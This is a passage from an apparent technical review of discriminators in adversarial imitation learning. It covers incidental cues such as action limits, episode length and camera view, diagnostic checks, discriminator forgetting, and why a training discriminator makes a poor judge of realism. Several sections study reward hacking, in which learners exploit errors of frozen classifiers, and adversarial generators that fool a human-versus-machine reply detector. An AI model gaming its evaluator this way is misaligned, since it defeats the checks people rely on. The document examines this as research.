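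Accuracy itself can fall when a restriction stops the network from learning a difference. A very small hidden layer may not be able to represent a subtle pattern in the order of actions. Heavy dropout makes it hard to use a pattern that depends on several inputs at once, and a discriminator with a very low learning rate may not yet recognise the learner's latest behaviour. Leaving actions out of the input removes any difference that appears only in them. But regularisation can raise accuracy on new samples if the network would otherwise have memorised a small set of demonstrations.

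Changing the samples can hide differences that even a better network could not recover. Konstantinidis and colleagues add random noise to the recorded drivers' actions before training their discriminator, matched to the randomness of the simulated drivers. This smooths the boundary between the two classes and helps the policy learn. But if people steer steadily and the simulated drivers make constant small corrections, the noise gives the people's steering the same jitter. A discriminator trained on those samples would have little basis for classifying jittery steering as artificial, although a passenger might notice it at once.

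## Finding which differences the discriminator relies on

A discriminator learns whatever separates its two datasets, including differences that have nothing to do with being human. *In-N-On* (2025) trains robots on recordings of both people and robots handling objects. A small feedforward network used the policy's internal features to classify whether the input showed a human or a robot, with 100% accuracy on held-out data. It could have done this without using anything about how people move, because the body in view is enough to distinguish the two.

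An incidental cue is a difference that comes from how someone recorded or simulated the behaviour, not from how the two agents behave. Such cues matter more as the learner improves. Suppose that movement and background vary independently within each dataset. The optimal logit is then a sum:

logit = ln(ρ_E(movement)/ρ_π(movement)) + ln(ρ_E/ρ_π)

As the learner learns to move like the expert, the movement term shrinks towards zero. The background term stays the same because the policy cannot change the background. If training succeeds, the output and the reward based on it end up depending only on the background. Żołna, Reed and colleagues (2019) described this shift in *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning* and argued that it makes a learner's performance deteriorate after early progress.

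### Action size and timing

The discriminator can use the size of actions to tell the learner from the expert, because engineers choose the largest command the learner can give and the expert may have worked under a different limit. The two datasets may also differ in how often actions were recorded. Giving both agents the same limits and recording rate removes these cues. Another option is to leave actions out of the discriminator's input, which helped with human demonstrations in the study by Orsini and colleagues.

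The discriminator can still recognize the expert from the speed of movement in the states, because people can move faster than many robots. Takebayashi, Perantoni and colleagues (2026), in *Experience-Based Feasibility-Aware Generative Adversarial Imitation from Observation under Embodiment Mismatch*, reduce the influence of demonstrations that the robot cannot reproduce. They train a second network to reconstruct transitions from the robot's own experience. If the network reconstructs a demonstrated transition badly, the robot has probably never done anything similar. Such transitions get a weight w near 0 in the discriminator's loss, while familiar ones get a weight near 1. The weights change as the robot learns to do more.

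In a test of this, a simulated point had to learn to reach a goal from ten demonstrations slow enough for it to copy and ten that were too fast. The point reached the goal in 15% of trials with GAIfO, the standard state-transition method, and in 90% with the weighted version.

The weights make the discriminator a better teacher but distort its verdicts. Repeating the derivation of the optimal discriminator with a weight on the expert's term gives

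D* = w·ρ_E / (w·ρ_E + ρ_π)

If both agents make a movement equally often and w is 0.25, D* is 0.2 instead of 0.5. The discriminator would therefore tend to classify a person who moves quickly as the learner.

### Recording artefacts and episode length

A discriminator may also be able to tell people from programs by how researchers reconstructed missing data. *KlaskTron-IL* (Sohm, Ramachandran and D'Andrea, 2026) provides recordings of people and programs playing Klask, a tabletop game in which each player uses a magnet under the board to move a peg and knock a ball into the opponent's goal. The researchers calculated the human players' actions from changes in the peg's estimated position. A person's recorded action therefore matches the peg's movement almost exactly, whereas a program's command can differ from the resulting movement because the motors have friction and delay. A discriminator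 that receives both actions and movements could identify people by this match. Calculating the programs' actions from positions too would remove the cue.

Besides sliding or sinking feet, human movement converted to a robot's proportions can contain body parts that pass through each other and sudden spikes in velocity (*Retargeting Matters*, 2025). The paper studies robots that track a recorded movement, not discriminators, but a classifier could easily detect a velocity spike. The most direct remedy is to process both agents' behaviour in the same way, or to replay the human movement in the learner's simulator, as in PDM.

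Episode length also differs for mundane reasons. The human episodes in KlaskTron-IL average about 727 steps, while the program's episodes, which the simulator stops after 250 steps, average about 144. A classifier of whole episodes could correctly label every episode longer than 250 steps as human.

Length affects even a discriminator that receives one step at a time. Suppose every episode starts from the same position and never returns to it. That position makes up 1/727 of the human steps and 1/144 of the program's, so D* there is 0.17, although neither player chose it. Absorbing states let a learner's reward account for length, but they do not remove the difference. To judge behaviour, it is better to compare excerpts of equal length from the same stage of the game.

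### Camera view and appearance

Cropping or editing removes some of the many incidental cues in images, as in the videos for the Navigation Turing Test, but other cues are spread across the whole image. In *Third-Person Imitation Learning*, Stadie, Abbeel and Sutskever (2017) filmed expert and learner from camera angles about 40 degrees apart in two simulated tasks, and changed the colour of a pendulum in a third. They expected an ordinary discriminator to pick up these differences quickly and rely mainly on them.

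Their remedy splits the discriminator into a feature extractor and two classifiers. One classifier predicts whether the behaviour is the expert's, and the other predicts which setting the image came from. During training, the program reverses the sign of the second classifier's error signal before it reaches the feature extractor. The extractor therefore learns features that help recognise the expert but make the setting hard to identify. The learner acquired reasonable policies on all three tasks, but performed much worse without the reversal.

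The method needs recordings of inexpert behaviour in the expert's setting. Otherwise "expert" and "expert's setting" would label the same images, and removing information about the setting would also remove information about expertise. This requirement limits the method's use in a classifier of human and artificial behaviour. Someone could run a program in the room where people gave their demonstrations, but if only people have human bodies, no recording can separate the body from the source of the behaviour. *In-N-On* uses the same reversal to make human and robot features alike, which helps a policy learn from both but removes the distinction a classifier would need.

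Removing information about the setting can also remove information about the task. When Stadie and colleagues gave the reversed signal too much weight, they could no longer recover an accurate reward. Changing the camera angle in the pendulum task left the features with too little information to learn from.

### Memorised block positions

Żołna and colleagues showed that incidental cues can arise even when the expert and learner have the same body, camera and room. People used a hand-held controller to guide simulated robot arms through tasks such as lifting a red block, giving 100 demonstrations of each task. The learner and the discriminator both received images, but the discriminator did not receive actions.

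Ordinary GAIL could learn to lift a red block, but it failed when the scene also contained a blue and a green block that had no part in the task. The discriminator had reached perfect accuracy by memorising where the blocks lay at the start of each of the 100 demonstrations. The learner could not earn more reward by lifting the red block well, because the discriminator could still recognise the learner's runs from the positions of the other blocks.

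To test this explanation, the researchers started the learner's training runs from block positions in the demonstrations, so the discriminator could no longer use the positions to identify the expert. With this change, a version of GAIL that ended runs early performed much better, even though its evaluation still used random positions.

General regularisation works poorly here because a restriction that stopped the discriminator from detecting the positions of blocks would also stop it from locating the red block, which it must do to give a useful reward. Spectral normalisation helped only slightly, and GAIL still failed with the extra blocks. Randomly changing the images' colours, cropping and rotation was necessary but not sufficient.

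The researchers' own method, TRAIL, uses images that should contain no evidence of skill. They took the first ten frames of each run, which last half a second to a second, before either agent has done much of the task. Anything that separates the expert's early frames from the learner's is probably incidental. With J for the usual discriminator objective, TRAIL maximises

J(all frames) − J(early frames) if accuracy on the early frames is at least 50%

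and J(all frames) otherwise. Whenever the discriminator can classify the early frames, training pushes it to unlearn whatever made this possible. TRAIL also ends a learner's run once its score has stayed above the run's median for ten steps in a row, so that successful behaviour remains rare in the learner's data.

On the task with extra blocks, TRAIL scored about 180 out of a possible 200, while GAIL with early stopping scored about 30. When the expert's gripper was a different colour from the learner's, TRAIL still outperformed the people it imitated, but GAIL with early stopping did worse than before. Early frames and recordings of random movements worked about equally well as sources of irrelevant images.

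TRAIL depends on someone deciding which images are irrelevant. Treating the first images of a run as irrelevant is reasonable for a robot that has to lift a block, but it may be wrong for a classifier of human behaviour. People often hesitate before they act, so the first second may contain some of the best evidence that a person is in control.

### Later remedies

Research after TRAIL has tried to remove incidental cues with methods that require less advance knowledge of them. *SeMAIL* (2023) learns separate representations of the task and its surroundings. When the expert and learner had different video backgrounds, a discriminator given all the information assigned the learner a probability near 0 of being the expert. Given only the task information, it assigned a probability close to 0.5, so the learner could again earn useful rewards.

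Ovinnikov and Buhmann (2023), in *Regularizing Adversarial Imitation Learning Using Causal Invariance*, instead use demonstrations from several settings. They penalise a discriminator if multiplying its logits by a constant would make them fit one of the settings better. Relying on a cue that predicts the expert in only some settings tends to incur this penalty. On a simulated ant, the penalty raised GAIL's score from 2,163 to 4,291, close to the expert's 4,304, though scores varied widely. They also report a consistent benefit in a navigation task, but only 16 of the 32 penalised versions outperformed the corresponding version without a penalty. The discriminator would not be penalised for relying on a cue that is present in every setting, such as the same camera.

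Another approach removes much of the effect of lighting, colour and texture before any network receives the images, and needs no extra training to do so. *Beyond Domain Randomization* (Ramazzina, Giammarino and colleagues, 2025) replaces each pixel with +1 if the logarithm of its brightness has risen by at least a set amount since the previous frame, −1 if it has fallen by at least that amount, and 0 otherwise. A pixel that brightens from 50 to 60 in a dim room gives the same result as one that brightens from 100 to 120 in a bright room, because both change by ln 1.2. The outline of a moving arm remains, so a human arm still looks different from a robot's.

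*Domain-Invariant Per-Frame Feature Extraction for Cross-Domain Imitation Learning with Visual Observations* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) also addresses differences between bodies. Its method first makes the features of single frames hard to assign to either body. Differences in speed and step size can remain, so the method then does the same for sequences of four frames. Removing these differences helps a learner with a different body, but a discriminator that ignored them could miss the rhythm that distinguishes a person's walk from a program's.

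### Four checks, in order

Start by comparing simple statistics of the two datasets. For each input, these include the range, the average, the spread, the share of values exactly at a limit and the typical change between steps. Episode lengths and recording rates belong in the comparison too. For any one input, let F_E(x) and F_π(x) be the shares of expert and learner samples with values up to x. The best classifier with a single cutoff on that input has

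accuracy = 1/2 + ½ · max |F_E(x) − F_π(x)|

If a cutoff on one simple measurement separates human from artificial behaviour with 99% accuracy, a neural network's 99% is no evidence that it has learned anything subtler. This check is quick and requires no discriminator, but it misses differences that appear only in combinations of inputs, such as the order of turns at the junctions.

The next check is a sweep, which varies one input of real samples across its range in the data, holds the others fixed and records the trained discriminator's logit at each value. The logit is easier to read than the probability, which hardly changes near 0 or 1. The size of the logit's change matters as much as its direction, so it helps to sweep every input and compare the resulting logit ranges.

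Sweeps can create impossible samples, such as a peg that is far from the ball it is hitting, and the discriminator's output on these is only extrapolation. Averaging the curves can also hide an effect. For a discriminator that has learned to recognise alternating turns, changing the first turn from left to right raises the output if the second turn is left and lowers it if the second is right. These changes cancel, so the average is flat even though the discriminator depends on both turns.

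A sweep describes one trained network, so finding out whether a cue is necessary for the classification requires removing or equalising the cue and training a new discriminator. Equalising is often better, because removing an input can also discard legitimate evidence. If accuracy falls to chance, the classification depended on that cue. If accuracy stays high, the original discriminator may still have used the cue, because the new one can rely on a different cue instead. For example, a different background and a different gripper colour can each identify the expert perfectly, so both must be removed or equalised.

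This check requires changing one thing at a time. In *TAD*, Zhu and Wang (2026) trained a robot policy to imitate another program that placed objects on a plate. Their first discriminator received states and actions and approached 99.8% accuracy within a few steps, but the policy did not improve. They suspected that the actions made the policy too easy to distinguish from the program. A later discriminator received only joint positions and was about 78% accurate, yet the policy's success rate stayed at its initial 26.2%.

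That comparison cannot isolate the effect of the actions, because Zhu and Wang also changed the reward, the regularisation and the stored data. In an intermediate version, the discriminator still received actions but was trained less, and its accuracy was already only 70–80%. The success rate later reached 68.8% with the same type of discriminator and a higher learning rate for the policy, although other settings also differed between these runs. An incidental cue may therefore have been present without being the main obstacle.

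A final check is to test the discriminator on people and tasks absent from its training data. Żołna and colleagues collected 25 further demonstrations of the task with extra blocks. The discriminator from GAIL with early stopping produced outputs approaching 1 for its training demonstrations but below 0.5 for the new ones, so it classified new human behaviour as the learner's. TRAIL's discriminator produced similar outputs for both sets.

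Testing a discriminator on new demonstrations reveals whether it has memorised its training data, but not whether it relies on a cue that all the expert's recordings share. A discriminator that recognises the expert's gripper by its colour will also pass a test on new recordings of the same gripper. The test should therefore vary the setting independently of who is acting, for instance by filming people in the robot's laboratory and the robot in the people's kitchen. If the discriminator labels kitchen recordings as human and laboratory recordings as robotic regardless of who appears in them, it has learned to recognise the rooms.

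### KlaskTron-IL as a worked case

The Klask experiments show how these checks apply to a discriminator that seemed to have learned something sensible. Sohm and colleagues trained GAIL for about 5 million steps in a simulator of their robotic Klask board. The discriminator received the positions and velocities of the ball and both pegs at a single moment, together with the action. They stopped updating it whenever its accuracy on the learner's samples exceeded 75%, to keep it from becoming too strong.

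The learner played poorly, even though training looked stable and the discriminator's loss (about 0.68) and accuracy (55–60%) might suggest that the learner had nearly matched the expert. It drifted passively towards the centre and put its own peg in the goal about 0.20 times per episode, compared with 0.16 for a behaviourally cloned policy.

The researchers then varied the distance between peg and ball in expert samples. The logit fell with every increase in distance (a rank correlation of −1.0), so the discriminator consistently treated staying close to the ball as expert behaviour. This is plausible, since the expert's own training had rewarded closeness to the ball. Sohm and colleagues suggest that such tests could help engineers design rewards even when the discriminator trains imitators poorly.

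A perfect rank correlation shows the direction of the effect but not its size. Over the whole sweep, the logit ranged from 0.00 to 0.09, which corresponds to a probability of 0.50 to 0.52. Under GAIL's reward formula, this gives rewards of 0.69 to 0.74, so moving from the farthest position to the closest would raise the reward by about 7%. Other influences on a learner's total reward could easily mask such a small gain.

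The action statistics show a much larger difference. The expert's commands were limited to ±0.2 m/s and the learner's to ±1.0 m/s. The trained learner gave commands exactly at its limit on 99.65% of steps. A rule that labelled every command faster than 0.2 m/s "learner" would classify about 99.8% of a balanced sample correctly, without any information about the game.

Sohm and colleagues caution that the discriminator may have separated the two agents by the size of their actions alone, so the narrow range of logits may not explain the poor play. They present the sweep as an analysis of how the discriminator's output responds to the state, not as evidence of a fundamental limitation of GAIL.

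The discriminator may not have made full use of action size, since doing so should have made it far more accurate than 60% and raised its outputs for the expert's samples well above 0.52. Perhaps the rule that paused its training kept it from learning the cue, or the learner began to use extreme commands only late in training. Varying the action size would show how strongly the discriminator responded to it. Retraining with both agents limited to ±0.2 m/s would show whether the learner plays better without the mismatch in action size.

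Neither test would show whether the discriminator can recognise people. The expert with the 0.2 m/s limit is a program, and it wins only 10% of its games against a recreational human player. The dataset's 27 minutes of human play could allow a comparison with people, once the discriminator can no longer identify the human data by its reconstructed actions and longer episodes.

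## Why a discriminator taken from training is an unreliable judge

Training produces a discriminator as well as a policy, and an engineer could reuse the discriminator as a test of realism. Removing incidental cues, such as different action limits, would make it a fairer test but not necessarily a good one. During training, the discriminator only has to distinguish the current learner from the expert well enough to help the learner improve. To judge realism, it would have to detect artificial behaviour from many sources and produce scores that are comparable across those sources.

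| | Training discriminator | Realism judge |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour to detect | The current learner's | That of many artificial agents, some of them unfamiliar |
| Sign of success | The policy improves | Few errors on new samples |
| Updates | Continue throughout training | Stop before any comparison between agents |
| Faults the learner has overcome | No longer matter | Still matter, because other agents may have them |

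### Forgetting old faults

Suppose a simulated walker drags its left foot early in training. The discriminator learns to detect this, and the walker loses reward and stops dragging the foot. From then on, neither the expert nor the walker shows the fault, so the discriminator's optimal output for it is undefined, and nothing in the training objective keeps the actual output low. Later updates, made for other reasons, may raise or lower that output.

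Liang, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Generative Adversarial Network Training is a Continual Learning Problem*, measured this effect on images. They trained a generator to produce handwritten digits and saved 70,000 of its images at regular intervals. They then trained a new discriminator to tell real digits from each saved set in turn, without access to the earlier sets. Its accuracy on each set dropped steeply when it moved on to the next. The experiment may exaggerate the problem because they trained the discriminator to convergence on every set, which does not happen in an ordinary GAN.

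Forgetting also harms training, because the learner can return to a fault that the discriminator no longer detects. In a simpler example from Liang and colleagues, the real data formed eight clusters in a ring, but the generator produced samples from only one. The discriminator learned to reject the excess there, the generator moved to another cluster, and this repeated around the ring until the generator returned to the first cluster. *On Catastrophic Forgetting and Mode Collapse in Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018) gives the same explanation, that the discriminator has no access to samples from earlier generators.

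The same thing happens with language models. In *Escaping the Verifier*, Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025) trained one model in two roles. The policy learned to imitate expert answers to arithmetic puzzles, mathematics problems and requests for poems, while the critic learned to tell the policy's answers from the expert's. When the critic was trained only on current answers, its success rate began to swing wildly after about 300 steps. They concluded that the policy was cycling through earlier kinds of answer that the critic could no longer recognise. They solved the problem by drawing half of the critic's training examples from a store of all the policy's past answers.

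Large buffers of old samples reduce forgetting and are common in current systems. *ADP* (2026), a method for training humanoid robots to walk, also trains its discriminator on a replay buffer. As long as the buffer contains some examples of the dragged foot, the discriminator's optimal output for them is 0 again, because the expert never drags its foot. Liang and colleagues avoided storing old samples by penalising changes to the weights that had mattered most for recognising them. This reduced forgetting but did not eliminate it.

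However, a buffer covers only one learner's history. Another team's walker might swing both arms in the same direction. If this learner never had that fault, its discriminator would not have been trained to detect it.

### Turing Learning

A discriminator can also become too specialised while the learner is doing well. Li, Gauci and Groß (2016), in *Turing learning*, developed a method similar to a GAN to infer the rules governing a swarm of robots. Each robot had a sensor that detected whether another robot was directly ahead. Its rule was four numbers, the speeds of its left and right wheels when the sensor detected a robot and when it did not. With the right four numbers, the robots gathered into a cluster. The expert was therefore a program with a known rule.

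In each simulated trial, a replica that followed a candidate rule, called a model, moved among ten robots that followed the true rule. The classifiers were small recurrent networks with 46 parameters. They used a robot's forward and turning speeds over ten seconds to classify it as genuine or a replica.

Li and colleagues improved the models and classifiers by simulated evolution instead of gradients. They kept 100 of each and ran the process 30 times, for 1,000 generations each time. A model's score was the share of classifiers it misled, and a classifier's score was the average of its accuracy on genuine robots and on replicas. The models learned the true rule well, with an average error between 0.01 and 0.07 in each of the four wheel speeds, on a scale from −1 to 1.

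The researchers then tested the classifiers on a much wider range of models. They combined 11 values for each of the four speeds to get 11⁴ = 14,641 models, from close imitations to robots that behaved nothing like the originals. They ran each classifier on every model in ten trials and counted the result as "replica" only if the classifier gave that label in all ten.

The classifier with the highest score during training improved for about five generations. Its accuracy on the wide test then fell and fluctuated between 62% and 80% for the rest of the run. When the researchers instead used the wide test to pick the best classifier in each generation, accuracy rose almost continuously and passed 95%, which shows that the population contained highly accurate classifiers that selection by training score had missed.

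Li and colleagues attribute this to the models' rapid progress. Two of the four speeds were close to their true values after about 50 generations and the other two after about 200, so later classifiers mostly judged very similar models. A classifier could get the top score by specialising in those few models, even if it would have accepted a crude imitation, because crude imitations had become rare.

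The strict rule for counting verdicts may explain some of the low scores. If trials are independent, a classifier that detects a given replica 90% of the time will detect it in all ten trials only 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35% of the time. The 95% figure is also slightly inflated, because the same test was used to choose the classifier. But the same rule applied to both groups of classifiers, and a gap of at least 15 percentage points is large for a bias that comes from selecting on so many models.

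An engineer who wants a judge could therefore save many versions of the discriminator and compare them on a wide range of behaviour. That range was easy to produce for a robot with four adjustable numbers. But nobody can list all the ways a program might imitate a person, so a test of human behaviour needs another source of varied imitations.

### The Adversarial Turing Test

One source of imitations is a program that searches for ones the classifier accepts. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2021) used this approach in *An Adversarially-Learned Turing Test for Dialog Generation Models* to train a classifier to distinguish human from machine replies on the discussion site Reddit. Here the expert was human, and the purpose of the training was to produce a good discriminator instead of a good generator.

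Both networks were based on the language model GPT-2. In the attack phase of each round, reinforcement learning trained the generator to write replies that the discriminator would score as human. The phase ended when the discriminator's accuracy fell below a threshold or the generator reached a limit on training steps. In the defence phase, the discriminator trained on the new replies until its accuracy recovered. The game ended once the discriminator withstood several attacks in a row.

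The procedure differs from a GAN mainly in that it resets the generator to its pretrained state at the start of every round and trains the discriminator on replies from all past rounds instead of only the latest. To make the attacks more varied, Gao and colleagues also used different levels of randomness in the generator's word choice and combined the discriminator's score with that of a second classifier, which recognises replies unrelated to the conversation. The combined score is the geometric mean of the two, so a reply that gets 0.9 from one and 0.1 from the other gets only 0.3 overall.

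The table compares the full method with three alternatives: a discriminator trained only on a fixed set of replies from the dialogue model DialoGPT, one trained as in a GAN, and one trained with resets and past attackers but without the measures for variety. Random guessing would score 0.5.

| Source of the machine's replies | Fixed data | As in a GAN | Without added variety | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
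| Repeats part of the conversation | 0.977 | 0.816 | 0.550 | 0.967 |
| DialoGPT, most likely words | 0.807 | 0.544 | 0.632 | 0.877 |
| DialoGPT, sampled words | 0.458 | 0.482 | 0.597 | 0.695 |
| Worst adversarial generator | 0.518 | 0.410 | 0.350 | 0.853 |
| GPT-3, most likely words | 0.699 | 0.780 | 0.732 | 0.857 |
| GPT-3, sampled words | 0.460 | 0.589 | 0.546 | 0.626 |

The GAN-style discriminator's accuracy on its worst attacker was 0.41, which is worse than guessing, because it had adapted to its latest opponent and lost accuracy on earlier ones. Training on all past attackers prevents this. Gao and colleagues also required the discriminator to reach the threshold on each past attacker separately. An average could have hidden a weakness, since accuracies of 0.95 on nine attackers and 0.41 on a tenth still average 0.90.

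Resetting the generator improves the attacks. In early rounds, the generator often learns to produce ungrammatical nonsense, which fools the discriminator because it wasn't trained on any. In round five, for example, the generator answered a question about why anything exists with garbled biblical English. Once a generator has learned to write nonsense, further training rarely brings it back to normal sentences. If it restarts from fluent text against a discriminator that already rejects nonsense, it has to find fluent replies that pass as human, which are much closer to what a judge will see in practice.

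The third column shows that these two changes were not enough. Without the measures for variety, the generator tended to find one kind of reply that worked in almost any conversation. The discriminator then learned little from each round, and its accuracy on the worst attacker was only 0.35. Gao and colleagues did not test the reset and the past attackers separately, so it is unknown which matters more.

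Even the full method scored lower on sampled text, at 0.695 for DialoGPT and 0.626 for GPT-3. Always picking the most likely word tends to produce bland replies such as "I don't know", while sampling picks words in proportion to their probability, which gives replies more of the variety of human ones. A single short reply may also contain little evidence of its source. The discriminator was trained on DialoGPT's replies, so unfamiliarity cannot explain why it scored lower on DialoGPT's sampled replies than on those built from the most likely words. For sampled GPT-3 text, its advantage over the GAN-style discriminator was under four percentage points.

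The score of 0.853 also doesn't estimate accuracy on new sources, because the adversarial generators came from the discriminator's own training, which continued until it could detect them. The GPT-3 results are a better guide, but GPT-3 dates from 2020, and there is no reason to expect the same accuracy on the far stronger language models of 2026.

### Weak by design or by accident

Engineers also deliberately restrain discriminators during training to avoid the early overconfidence that *Feature-Based vs. GAN-Based Learning from Demonstrations* (2025) calls discriminator saturation. *AMP* reports that the gradient penalty on the discriminator was the most important of the system components it compared. *Learning Context-Aware Motion Priors for Humanoid Control* (2026) still lists gradient penalties and limits on the logits among the usual additions. *Generative Adversarial Post-Training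 Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction* (2025), which trains a model to play chords along with a musician, instead updates the discriminator once for every five policy updates during the first 200 steps.

An evaluator who reused one of these discriminators would want to remove its restrictions and train it for longer, which amounts to building a new classifier. Without that extra training, accuracy near 50% could result from either a good learner or a poor discriminator. In the Klask experiments, accuracy was near 50% when the learner played poorly.

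The critic in *Escaping the Verifier* shows the same ambiguity more clearly, because it can declare a tie and did so often both when training worked and when it failed. In the version that worked, it declared a tie in about 70% of comparisons after about 150 training steps. It declared a tie every time when Cai and colleagues stopped it from reasoning in words before its verdict, and also when they trained without the store of past answers and training collapsed.

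On the mathematics problems, the critic earned 1 for identifying the expert's answer, 0.55 for declaring a tie and 0 for choosing the policy's answer. To maximise its expected reward, it should declare a tie whenever its probability of choosing correctly is below 0.55. A tie therefore means that the critic cannot reliably tell the answers apart, even if they differ. The final policy in these tests solved only about 41% of the problems, so many of the ties probably involved one right answer and one wrong one.

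A simple way to check a result near 50% is to give the discriminator obviously artificial behaviour, such as random actions or recordings from early in training. If it also scores these near 0.5, its score for the finished learner is not very informative. If it classifies them as artificial, the learner has at least improved on them, but a stronger classifier might still detect the learner easily.

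### Exploiting a fixed classifier

A co-trained discriminator is, however, harder to exploit than a fixed classifier. Any classifier makes errors, and a learner that trains against a fixed one for long enough will tend to find them. A co-trained discriminator can correct an error once the learner starts to exploit it.

In *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Chi, Wu and colleagues (2025) compared a frozen discriminator with one that kept learning. They trained small language models to imitate the replies of a larger one, GPT-5-Chat, using a discriminator's score as the reward. In one version, they trained the discriminator on replies from a frozen student, then froze the discriminator and trained the student against it. After about 300 steps, the student was writing replies of up to 1,300 tokens (words or parts of words) that were quite unlike its teacher's. When the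 discriminator kept learning alongside the student, training stayed stable for thousands of steps.

Simulated movement gives similar results. *SMP* (Mu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used AMP to train a simulated human figure together with its discriminator, then froze the discriminator and used it to train a new policy on the same task. The figure had to reach a target in one of 12 styles of movement, and a separate classifier checked the style. The classifier recognised the intended style 96.2% of the time when the discriminator was trained alongside the policy and 20.5% of the time when it was frozen.

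The problem was much less visible in the task scores. In a style where people walk with their arms spread like an aeroplane's wings, the policy with the frozen discriminator scored 0.871 on the task, slightly above the co-trained version's 0.867, but the separate classifier did not recognise the style at all. When the figure had to copy single movements such as a cartwheel, freezing the discriminator raised its average position error from 4.6 to 24.6 centimetres.

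These discriminators failed on the same tasks for which they had just trained good policies. Mu and colleagues explain that a new policy produces movements unlike those in the discriminator's recent training, so the discriminator gives them misleading rewards. Forgetting may contribute, since the discriminator's early training probably included the clumsy movements of an untrained policy. The discriminator's accuracy also fell as the new policy trained, which suggests that the policy was learning to exploit the discriminator's errors.

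A learner could also exploit the errors of a classifier that was trained separately, if someone later used that classifier as a reward. This danger applies to the classifiers in *Navigation Turing Test (NTT)*, which Devlin, Georgescu and colleagues (2021) trained separately to judge movement in a video game. They suggest that such classifiers, if accurate enough, could help to train more human-like agents.

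Updating the discriminator also has limits. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, finds that updates reduce the exploitation of outdated classifiers, but warns that the policy and its evaluator can come to share errors. For instance, if the discriminator's input leaves out the feet, a walker can slide across the floor without losing reward, however often the discriminator is updated. The survey recommends checks from outside the training loop, such as human preferences.

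### Scores without a common scale

A discriminator that resists exploitation is better for training, but that does not make its scores comparable. Two agents that each score 0.5 with their own co-trained discriminators are not necessarily equally realistic, because one discriminator may have had a stronger penalty or a lower learning rate. Even within one training run, Cai and colleagues note, the critic may give high scores to very different answers at different steps.

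Some discriminators do not output probabilities at all. ADP trains its discriminator to output +1 for reference movement and −1 for the learner's, and minimises the squared error. Without the gradient penalty, the optimal output is

(ρ_E − ρ_π)/(ρ_E + ρ_π) = 2D* − 1

An output of 0.2 on this scale corresponds to a probability of 0.6, so the conversion is easy. No such conversion exists for the discriminator that Chi and colleagues use. Its loss depends only on the difference between two scores for the same prompt:

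loss = −ln σ(score of teacher's reply − score of student's reply)

Here σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). Adding 5 to every score would leave the loss unchanged, so two such discriminators could agree on every comparison even if one scored everything 5 points higher. A score of 3 therefore has no meaning on its own.

Comparing agents requires a single fixed classifier that scores all of them under the same conditions. Using one agent's training discriminator would bias the comparison, either for or against that agent. The agent has learned to avoid the discriminator's penalties, which gives it an advantage. But the discriminator was also trained on that agent's particular faults and may miss those of the others.

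### Motion priors that need no learner

Recent work on simulated characters and robots replaces the discriminator with a motion prior, a model of how people typically move that learns from human movement alone. Cheng, Zargarbashi and colleagues (2026), in *FMP*, point out that an adversarial discriminator needs retraining for every policy, with access to all the human recordings each time. A motion prior can stay frozen and be reused for many policies.

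SMP, the method of Mu and colleagues, is one example. It trains a diffusion model on the recordings, adds random noise ε to a short clip of the character's movement, and asks the model to predict the noise. If the prediction is ε̂, the basic reward is

r = exp(−w · ‖ε̂ − ε‖²)

where w sets how quickly the reward falls as the error grows. As in DRAIL, a small error suggests that the sample resembles the training data. The full method averages the error over three levels of noise, because heavy noise works better for movements far from the data and light noise reveals finer faults.

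Unlike AMP's frozen discriminators, the frozen SMP model trained good policies. On average, it matched co-trained AMP in both the style test and the copying of single movements, although it did much worse on a skipping style (64.6% against 98.5%). In a ball-dodging task, it scored 0.733 and AMP scored 0.233. Noise probably helps the model handle unfamiliar movements, and it has never specialised in judging any particular learner.

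FMP produces a reward that is easier to inspect. It takes the last 0.2 seconds of a robot's movement, partly obscures them with noise, and uses a frozen flow-matching model to restore a more natural version. The robot earns more reward the closer its movement is to that version, so an engineer can see which parts of the body differ. The model can also take account of the task, which matters because a well-formed tennis stroke at the wrong moment looks natural but misses the ball. A single policy learned both forehand and backhand only when the model was given where and when the ball would arrive.

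A frozen prior is closer to being a judge of realism than a discriminator taken from training, because its raw error does not depend on which agent it trained against. Rewards are still not comparable between training runs, because both SMP and FMP divide the error by a running average from the policy's own training. The same movement could therefore receive a higher reward in a run that began badly. Someone comparing agents should use the raw errors, with the same noise for every agent.

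These priors would also miss some differences. FMP's window of 0.2 seconds is far too short to reveal a plan. And since a prior is trained only on human movement, it measures how typical a movement is, not how strongly it indicates a person or a machine. Mu and colleagues warn that heavy noise can favour generic, averaged movement, so a program with an average walk might score better than a real person with a limp. Mu and colleagues used the separate classifier, rather than SMP's own reward, to show that their characters moved in the right style.

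### Training, selection and certification

Selecting behaviour by its score creates a milder version of the problem with training on that score. Suppose 20 agents are equally realistic, and each one's score has a random error with a standard deviation of three percentage points. The highest of the 20 scores will be about 5.6 points too high on average. Retesting the winner on new samples removes this chance advantage, but if an agent won because the judge consistently fails to detect its particular fault, the same judge will miss that fault again.

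Chi and colleagues saved a version of each student every 50 steps, about 48 in a full run. They chose the version that another language model, GPT-4o, scored highest, excluding any whose replies were too long. GPT-4o also gave the scores in their main results, where the largest student scored 52.1 and its teacher 51.7. This lead is small, and the selection may explain some of it. Their human evaluation is more independent. In almost all comparisons, people preferred the new method's replies more than half the time and the alternative's less than 30% of the time.

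A discriminator taken from training can still be useful for selecting outputs if something else checks the result. Cai and colleagues had their largest model write 16 answers to each mathematics problem and used its critic to choose one by a knockout tournament. This raised accuracy, measured against the answer key, from 57.8% to 68.4%.

Human-like behaviour has no set of correct answers to check against, so it has to be judged by people or by a classifier that was not used to train or select the agent. A score that was used for either purpose is not independent evidence that the behaviour is human-like, because the agent was trained or chosen to score well.

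## Building a separate classifier to judge realism

Most of the work in building a realism judge goes into choosing the behaviour it will compare. Much of the recent experience comes from user simulators, which are programs that imitate a person talking to a chatbot or searching the web. Companies use them to test a product before real customers do, so they need to know how closely the simulated users resemble real ones.

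### The question and the people

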